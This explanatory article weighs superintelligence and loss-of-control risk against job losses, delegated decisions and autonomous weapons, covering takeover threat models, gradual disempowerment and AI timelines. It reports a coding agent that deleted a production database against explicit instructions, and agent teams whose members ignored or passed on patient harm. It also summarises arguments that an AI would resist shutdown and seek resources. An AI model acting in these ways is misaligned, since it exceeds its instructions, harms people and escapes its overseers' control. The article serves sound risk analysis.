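# How the timing of superintelligence risk affects its priority against near-term AI harms

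## What is being compared, and why loss of control was called the later problem

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much effort a future danger should receive while present ones remain unsolved. The future danger is loss of control, in which machines far more capable than people might one day act in ways that nobody can correct. The present dangers include lost jobs, decisions that institutions hand over to software, and weapons that can choose their own targets. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have commonly called loss of control "long-term" and the other problems "near-term". Some have taken these labels to mean that the nearer harms should take priority and superintelligence can wait. Others answer that a danger of this size needs close study well before it arrives.

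### The terms of the comparison

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* started much of the modern debate about it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes his similar definition, under which a mind must far outdo human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every human at chess does not meet this standard, which also covers planning, persuasion, research and nearly everything else that people do by thinking.

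Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. Researchers usually describe it as a result of superintelligence, but a less capable system might also cause it if it ran something that people could not switch off without serious harm.

How distant loss of control looks depends partly on how it is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, limits the term to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, although they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses a broader definition, under which loss of control begins when people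 can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, say that this has arguably happened already, citing a coding system that deleted a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They sort such events into three degrees: deviations, which are easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. The dispute about timing concerns events that are hard or impossible to reverse, rather than incidents like the deleted database, which have already happened.

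The near-term harms considered here are those that current or soon-expected AI systems cause through their effects on work, delegation and weapons. Workers may lose jobs, pay or the entry-level posts where careers start. Delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system with little or no human review of each case. It does harm when the system errs and nobody checks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that people who rely on AI tools tend to trust the output without enough scrutiny. The weapons of most concern are those that select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, which is also a form of delegation, with lethal stakes.

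Attention here means several limited resources, including money, researchers, legislative time, news coverage and public concern, which can't be freely exchanged for one another. A parliament that spends a session on a bill on advanced AI can't use that session for employment law, but a donor who funds research on superintelligence might never have given the money to a trade union. A labour economist can't easily retrain to study the inner workings of neural networks. Anyone who claims that one problem takes attention from another therefore has to say which resource they mean.

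### The argument from nearness and the reply to it

The case for putting loss of control lower on the list runs as follows.

1. The near-term harms are already here.
2. Loss of control needs systems that do not yet exist.
3. Nearer problems deserve attention first.
4. So loss of control should get less attention than the near-term harms.

A commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, makes this case almost step by step. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) urges policymakers and researchers to give most of their time and energy to more urgent risks, arguing that superintelligence is remote and resources are shrinking. The four steps depend on that second reason, because if attention were plentiful, both problems could get all they needed and neither would have to take priority. The commentary also relies on a low assessment of AI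 agents' ability to do AI research, which progress since July 2025 has made outdated. That weakens its version of step 2 but doesn't affect step 3.

The reply starts from a different view of what makes a problem deserve attention.

1. Priority depends on how bad a harm could be and how much present work could reduce it. A late date settles neither.
2. Loss of control could be far worse than the near-term harms, and it may allow no second attempt.
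3. Safeguards against it may take longer to prepare than the time that remains once the danger is obvious.
4. Nobody can tell how far steps 2 and 3 hold without studying the danger in detail.
5. So assessment in depth has to begin now.

This conclusion is only that the risk should be assessed. It doesn't imply that superintelligence should get the largest share of resources. Even the Brookings commentary says that research on AI systems with the wrong goals "can and should continue". A person could hold both conclusions, provided that a thorough assessment takes few resources compared with the work on present harms. The disagreement is over how much each should get, and over what should follow if the assessment's findings are alarming. Official research agendas already include some work on such assessment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in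 July, has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment.

Most of the premises are factual claims or forecasts that events could confirm or refute. Evidence bears on whether AI is putting people out of work, whether existing systems could escape control, and how long a safeguard takes to build. The first step of the reply is a value judgement, and so is step 3 of the first argument if it is read as a plain preference for dealing with sooner harms before later ones. But people often defend that preference on practical grounds, saying that present problems are better understood and that working on them does more good. That is a factual claim about results, and it could turn out false for a particular problem.

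Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, list other values that can underlie people's priorities. Some people believe that we owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later. Others give priority to the worst off, and so would work on AI and social justice. Forecasts about superintelligence will not change either group's priorities much.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. It then paired optimists with pessimists and traced each disagreement to its root. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), about 40% of the roots were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts and 11% were value judgements. On employment, 48% were forecasts and 7% were value judgements. This suggests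 that evidence could narrow much of the dispute, but the pairs disagreed about how dangerous a single risk is, not about which risk should take priority. Ranking risks requires a common scale, and values probably matter more there. Speakers also left more than two in five of their value premises unstated, and people are likely to leave out a premise such as "nearer first" because it sounds like common sense.

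### How loss of control came to be the later problem

Concern about losing control of AI dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He added the condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He and others of his generation expected human-level AI soon. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that when those predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and talk of human-level machines became slightly disreputable. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that his colleagues feared to "risk losing our respectability" over it. Superintelligence therefore came to be seen as a far-future problem partly because researchers honestly thought it was far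 off, and partly because they were protecting their reputations after the failed predictions.

Bostrom's book and the rapid success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, brought the subject back in the mid-2010s. A reaction soon followed, and its best-known statement was Kate Crawford's 2016 opinion article in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, complained that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" distracted from discrimination that developers were already building into machine-learning systems. In her closing lines, which the blog Boing Boing reproduced, she observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, whereas for people who already face marginalization or bias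 "the threats are here". Her objection was partly about timing and partly about who bears the harm, so it would keep some of its force even if superintelligence were due next year.

In October 2016, Baum (2016), a researcher on global catastrophic risks, described two settled camps in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argued that some actions could serve both. That same season, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed that superintelligence was close. They were right about that, and the exchange shows how the two sides talked past each other, since Etzioni was disputing a forecast that his opponents did not rely on.

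Baum's 2018 paper called the two camps "presentists", who hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. He warned that this was a generalization and that some experts accept both claims. Many presentists want to work on real systems and distrust speculation that nobody can test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for example, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. One group of futurists wants to build machines with general intelligence. The other argues from ethics that future lives count as much as present ones, and that there could be vastly more of them than there are people now. On that view, even a small chance of a catastrophe centuries away deserves attention, and the main competing priorities are nuclear war and climate change rather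 than near-term AI. Baum found it ironic that a principle of equality underlies both the objection to racial bias in software and these futurists' readiness to pass over that bias.

### Four things that "near" and "long-term" can mean

Prunkl and Whittlestone's objection to all this is that the two labels bundle together questions with separate answers. They found four of them in the literature:

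- capabilities: whether the concern is with today's systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further into the future;
- certainty: how well people understand the problem, and how speculative it is;
- extremity: how large the harm could be.

Each is a matter of degree, and writers switch between them, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. A present-day system with effects that last for generations fits neither description well. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that the two sets of issues are closely connected, but it also introduces the third dimension, certainty,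 by describing the longer-term concerns as "less certain".

Once the dimensions are apart, the four problems line up differently on each.

| Problem | Capability required | When the impacts fall | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Present systems for some tasks; more advanced ones for broad displacement | Now for some workers; social effects may build over decades | Some early signs; economists disagree about the total | Moderate for most people affected, very large in sum |
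| Delegation | Present systems, including poor ones | Now; lost skills and entrenched injustice build slowly | Many known failures; weak measurement of lasting effects | Usually limited in each case; severe in critical systems |
| Weapons | Present systems; more advanced ones widen their use | Now and in future wars | Clear danger to civilians; unclear effect on how wars start and spread | Up to mass casualties |
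| Loss of control | More advanced systems than those of early 2026, on the strict definition | From an unknown date, possibly for ever | Wide disagreement among experts | From a costly emergency to extinction |

Loss of control stands clearly apart only in the first column. The distinction is already less clear in the second. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that damage to employment and shared prosperity may seem short-term but could set off a chain of effects that ends in catastrophe. The expected date for loss of control has also moved closer. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) notes that a leading analysis from 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He proposed dropping the word "long-term" because it is confusing when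 applied to something that leading experts think may happen this decade.

Near-term harms are usually treated as more certain than loss of control, and this is partly true. Knowledge of loss of control rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and Swoboda and colleagues remark that leading figures differ so wildly about the risk that at least one group of experts must be fundamentally wrong. But present harms can also be poorly understood, and their size very uncertain. In 2016 Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that there were "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" of deployed AI on human populations, according to Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing,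 and no agreement among economists about future effects.

Doubt about whether loss of control will ever happen is also separate from doubt about when. The philosophical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments that advanced AI would seek power over people, and notes that such doubts may make work on other causes, such as poverty and global health, relatively more attractive. A sceptic of this sort would give the risk a low priority whatever the timeline, while someone who thinks the catastrophe likely could expect it in forty years and still rank it first.

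The futurist case is strongest on extremity, though the available numbers do not show a clear gap between futurist risks and near-term harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 AI risks over the following five years. Catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 9% for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Overreliance on AI, the category closest to delegation, ranked 20th in expected severity, but its chance of catastrophe was still above 5%.

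So the panel saw loss of control, supposedly the later problem, as a non-negligible risk before 2030, and unemployment, supposedly the milder problem, as more than a mild harm. The panel's categories fit this comparison only loosely, because misalignment is one cause of loss of control and the weapons category includes biological and nuclear arms as well as autonomous ones. The top band of the severity scale also covers both a recession that costs $100 billion and human extinction, so the ratings don't capture the difference that futurists care about. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Loss-of-control scenarios also vary widely in severity. Stix and colleagues found 12 in the literature that were concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. The estimates ranged from about $30 billion to $550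 trillion, and four of the scenarios ended in human extinction.

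## Jobs, delegated decisions and weapons: how far they have come and how they could lead to loss of control

Some of the present harms from job losses, delegated decisions and weapons are harder to attribute to AI than people assume. Several researchers also argue that loss of control could grow slowly out of these problems, without any single moment at which machines take over. People who argue for dealing with nearer harms first treat loss of control as a separate, later problem. If the researchers are right, nearness can't settle how to rank the two, because some work on the present problems would also be early work on loss of control.

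### Work

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had followed its 2005–19 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Continuing that trend would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, rather than to layoffs.

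The shortfall can't be read as the number of jobs lost to AI, because the researchers themselves caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of it. The estimate also depends heavily on which sectors are included. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier analysis by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, put the gap in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services at about 3 million jobs, or 2 million after a generous allowance for error. The timing also makes it hard to blame AI alone. April 2023 was only five months after the launch of ChatGPT, when few firms could have replaced office staff with it, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that these sectors began cutting jobs long before AI advances threatened them.

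Comparisons between more and less exposed jobs come closer to isolating AI's effect. Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025) found that, after controlling for industry and time trends, a rise of 10 percentage points in a role's exposure to AI went with an 11% drop in demand for entry-level workers and a 7% increase in demand for more senior ones. Interest rates are hard to credit for that pattern because they ought to hurt both groups. But the firm, which sells workforce data, also says that AI doesn't explain the whole decline in entry-level demand. The November estimate is consistent with these findings. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely moved in the wider economy.

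This is all consistent with the more reassuring findings of 2025. In an analysis published by Brookings, the Budget Lab at Yale found mainly stability in the mix of occupations in the American workforce over the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. A national average can stay flat while one age group in a few occupations does badly, and SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, suggests that AI may be creating such pockets of disruption. Human resources executives say they see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and in posts they decide not to fill.

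Call centres should give a clearer signal, since chatbots already do much of the same work. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The industry had grown through every earlier wave of automation since 2009, but the latest eight quarterly readings all showed a fall from the year before, the only such falls among 70 readings in that period.

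The evidence from individual countries is more mixed. In the Philippines, an industry association puts full-time staff at 1.68 million and rising, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labour across countries because it removes language barriers, which would move some jobs abroad instead of abolishing them. Jamaica's outsourcing sector has lost a third of its jobs in two years, and the head of its trade association blames low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of skilled workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). Industry bodies have reasons to play down the threat from AI, but the Jamaican case shows how easily a reader could mistake any large drop in these jobs for proof of automation.

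The cause hardly matters to people who can't find a first job. But whether job losses could lead to loss of control depends on how far the economy as a whole still relies on human work, and that has changed little. The United States has gained a net total of about 3.7 million jobs since April 2023. The decline in office jobs would be an early step towards loss of control only if it spread to most kinds of work and people found nothing else that employers needed them to do.

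Cuts to junior hiring would fit an early stage of such a process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms and individuals will stop investing in human skills once they expect machines to take over a task, even before the machines can do it. This leaves fewer skilled people later, which makes handing over the task more attractive. A firm that hires no juniors this year will have fewer experienced staff in ten years, whatever AI can do by then.

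### Delegated decisions

Delegating decisions to software has caused widespread harm even when the software was far cruder than present AI. In the second half of the 2010s, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income. It then sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Officials had removed the staff checks that used to catch such errors, and the scheme ran for years despite complaints. Although people suffered badly, this was not a loss of control in the sense that matters here, because the government could switch the scheme off, and eventually did so and repaid the money.

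AI agents add a further problem because they carry out tasks on their own as well as making decisions. The coding agent that deleted a production database against instructions is a small example. Companies now also run agents in teams, and careful experiments have studied such teams.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would push the average cost above $1,000, so the agents had to choose between the goals. The single agent did the whole job, while in the team a manager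 agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent.

The teams' software tended to miss more sepsis cases than a single agent's, which on paper meant more deaths. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, a difference of about 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and close to zero for the weakest two. More capable models don't always make worse teams, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that tests of a single agent don't let an operator predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

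They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people in a group each leaving a problem to someone else. A team could miss the harm because no agent ran the finished system on real data, or an agent could see the harm but ignore it, explain it away or pass it on because it lay outside its own part. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. However, an AI model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts, and the link was much weaker on the news task, so the explanation is well supported for the sepsis task but only plausible for other settings.

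Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective approach was to have the manager write down the safety goals for the whole system and to put one agent in charge of meeting them, with power to change anyone's code. A similar arrangement also worked well on ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious, for the one model with a clear gap.

The experiments used only Claude models, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals, which exaggerates how often teams would face one. A simple organisational change also closed most of the gap. Yet the harm came from how the teams were organised. No agent was rebellious or had a harmful aim. Each roughly followed its instructions, but agents that went beyond their instructions would pose other dangers. The agent that corrected the problem was also an AI, so a company could adopt the remedy and still have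 no person who knew how the system worked.

Delegation weakens human control when taking a decision back becomes too difficult. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push in this direction, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would be outcompeted by those that give machines more authority. Machines would come to act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. The Australian government was able to end Robodebt without halting the welfare system. It would be much harder to order a system switched off if the agency using it had gone twenty years without staff who could do the work themselves.

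### Weapons

Armies publish little about what their weapons do without human control, so the evidence is thinner here than for jobs. In the most cited case, a United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed someone while operating autonomously. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target on the final approach after jamming has cut the radio link, though a person has usually picked the target by then. These drones automate the end of an attack more than the decision to attack, but enabling them to choose their own targets would mainly require changes to their software.

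Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on especially harmful conventional weapons. A group of government experts had until the convention's review conference in late 2026 to work out elements of an agreement, but it decides by consensus, so any single military power can block a binding text. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

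Such weapons could weaken human control in two ways. The first involves relations between states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that fear of falling behind a rival in AI can push governments to invest in lethal autonomous weapons, skip safety precautions and cooperate less. All of these would make a later crisis with more capable AI harder to manage. The second involves a government and its own people. Rulers have always needed soldiers willing to fight, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of machines would remove that check, even if every machine obeyed its orders perfectly.

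### How institutions could stop needing people

The case of the soldiers is an example of a wider argument that Kulveit and colleagues make about economies, cultures and states. Large institutions serve people fairly well at present, they argue, but do not do so by nature. People steer them openly, through votes, strikes and what they buy, and institutions also need human labour and thought to function. This dependence may matter more than the open steering, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

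In the economy, firms need workers and pay them wages. Workers spend those wages, so firms make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work instead, the money now paid in wages would by default go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to produce what people need. Strikes would also lose their force, because firms would no longer need the strikers' labour.

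States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, and historians have argued that this dependence pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Culture has depended on people too, because ideas have so far needed human minds to spread. This limited how destructive an idea could become, since one that ruined the community holding it would lose the people who spread it. Ideas that machines write, share and select among themselves would not face that limit.

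Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions would become less able to correct one another, because the companies that gain from replacing people would use their wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. That would make it harder, for example, for voters to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Eventually people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even if no machine had planned it. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this, because the problem is the incentives around the systems. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

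The outcome need not look like a disaster at first. In the milder version, people stay rich through capital or public payments, while the economy increasingly serves purposes other than theirs. In the harsher version, they can't afford land, energy or food because machines use them more profitably. In one of the paper's illustrations, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for some time as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. If that model is roughly right, healthy wages and employment are a poor guide to how far the process has gone.

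The weakest link is the claim that institutions turn away from people once they stop needing them.

 

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of this argument. Saudi Arabia funds much of its government with oil revenue and has never needed to bargain with its citizens over an income tax, and they have little say in how it rules. Norway also grew rich on oil but has stayed a democracy with generous public services. It had strong democratic institutions before the oil came, which suggests that a society can keep its government tied to its citizens if it secures that tie in time. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example does not cover the situation the argument describes.

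### Slow and sudden catastrophe

The most widely used names for the two routes come from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under the decisive hypothesis, superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

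She uses systems analysis to explain how small harms add up. A local failure spreads through connected systems, each of which amplifies it, and past some threshold the whole changes state abruptly, as glass breaks under rising pressure. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and lost rights have weakened society, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The scenario shows how these harms could interact but includes no estimate of how likely that is, and the missing American office jobs amount to far less than 40%.

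Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a more modest version of the case two years earlier. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that would not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle. War between great powers is the usual example. They argued that AI already in use could be such a factor, because it shifts power among states, companies and citizens and damages the flow of reliable information. This argument requires no forecast about superintelligence. But they set out to show that these causal routes exist, and deliberately left aside AI's benefits and the net effect, so readers can't judge from the paper how much weight the routes deserve.

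The collapse Kasirzadeh describes and the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe require different levels of AI capability, which affects when each could happen. A weakened society could collapse with quite ordinary AI, without any machine having escaped human control. Gradual disempowerment can happen in a thriving economy, but it requires machines that outcompete people in almost every role, which is close to the definition of superintelligence. So the slow route to loss of control may begin early, but the systems that cause today's harms can't complete it, and its final stages depend on much the same advances in capability as the sudden route.

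### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts leave out politics. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that history gives little support to this picture, because people interpret new technologies, organise against them and change their course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

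The objection counts against any claim that present trends naturally end in disempowerment. Resistance is already visible in the debate over jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create work in care, education and public services, with full employment as the goal. Such a policy would preserve the tie that Kulveit and colleagues expect to loosen, provided the jobs gave people real bargaining power and not just money.

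Kulveit and colleagues did consider why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. Their answer about companies capturing politics explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. The timing of resistance probably matters a lot, since workers who can still strike and soldiers who can still refuse orders have more leverage than people nobody needs. Jedlička instead expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity. On his view, the gradual scenarios are less likely to unfold as written, but serious disruption might come sooner.

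### Which present harms could grow

A present harm can grow into loss of control if it makes itself harder to correct. Biased hiring tools mostly don't do this. A biased tool can damage thousands of careers, perhaps unnoticed for years, but a regulator can test it, applicants can sue and an employer can replace it, and the bias makes none of these steps harder. Kasirzadeh also accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. If every large employer relied on the same few systems and had no staff left who could judge a candidate, people would have lost some control over who gets work, even if the systems were perfectly fair. The case against biased hiring rests on its harm to applicants and doesn't depend on the risk from superintelligence.

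Job losses divide in a similar way. Workers who lose one job and find another may suffer a lasting loss of income, but the economy still needs them. A permanent fall in the demand for human work is harder to reverse, because it takes away the wages and bargaining power people could have used to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a route from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes at the end of that route, through managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. A government could meet those needs by paying people, but Kulveit and colleagues raise the question of whether states would keep doing so.

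Of the three, delegating decisions is the most directly connected to loss of control. Each time an institution hands a decision to software, it can lose some of the skill and staff it would need to take that decision back, even if the software works well. Autonomous weapons weaken human control in some cases but not others. If an autonomous drone kills civilians by mistake, the harm is terrible, but commanders can still ground the other drones. An autonomous force that lets a government do without soldiers, or that reacts too fast for commanders to intervene, removes a check that people might badly need later.

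A sudden loss of control would require none of these developments. A country with full employment, officials who reviewed every benefit decision and a ban on autonomous weapons could still lose control of a superintelligence built in one of its laboratories. The standard argument that this could happen, which Kasirzadeh summarises, is that a machine could be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, and that many different goals would give it reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. Philosophers dispute the second claim in particular.

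The present harms can change how capable such a system would have to be to take control. Taking over a society that people still run themselves would be very hard. It would be easier where machines already manage the power grid, the banks and the armed drones, and where switching them off would cause a disaster. Widespread delegation could therefore bring forward the date of a sudden loss of control, apart from the effect of handing AI research to AI.

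## When loss of control could become possible

Most recent forecasts of superintelligence depend on how much AI research people hand over to AI. AI systems that help improve AI can bring the next generation sooner, and that generation can then help more. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Much of the gap between forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 and forecasts of around 2040 comes from disagreement about how strong the loop will be.

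Forecasters can't easily predict directly when AI will become capable enough that people could lose control of it, because that depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. Instead, they choose a capability they can define, then estimate when AI will reach it. They don't all choose the same one, so two forecasts that look contradictory may be about different things.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

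The first milestone used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add two harder milestones. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

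Toby Ord prefers the term transformative AI. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His milestone is the closest of these to the arrival date because it refers directly to takeover.

Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She had defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. A much weaker milestone would be the first time AI could make any progress without people. The two milestones might be years apart, but both could be described in a headline as "automated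 AI research".

### How a trend becomes a date

Forecasters mostly extend a trend until it reaches the level they think a milestone requires. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures each model's "time horizon", which is how many hours a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. But nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite value does.

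In August 2026 they therefore turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple model assumes that this factor minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If each takes three and a half months, which is closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it would arrive in about November 2027.

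The calculation's accuracy depends on the estimate of uplift, and the evidence for that varies widely. A METR study found uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, gave an average estimate of 4. The forecasters also anchored their full model to time horizons and to AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this mildly encouraging, but the same people chose the assumptions each time.

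Their overall forecasts for the automated coder, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

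The three forecasters agree closely on how soon the automated coder might arrive, but Lifland's 90% date is forty years later than Kokotajlo's. All three distributions have a long tail of late dates because it can't arrive before the present, but obstacles could delay it by decades.

### Why one year is a poor summary

Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to show how a single date can mislead when a forecast has this shape. Kokotajlo's most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Reporting 2028 as his prediction would therefore hide that he thought it would probably arrive later, if at all.

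His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. That is a better summary, but most people would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five, whereas he gave an 80% chance of arrival between 2027 and some time after 2050. An average would be worse still, because the possibility of very late arrival pulls it later, and it has no finite value if there is any chance that such AI never comes.

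The same forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

Giving a single year has caused problems for Kokotajlo himself. He and his colleagues named their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* after the year he then thought most likely, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explains that other members had later medians and suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Many newspapers still reported the scenario as a prediction for 2027.

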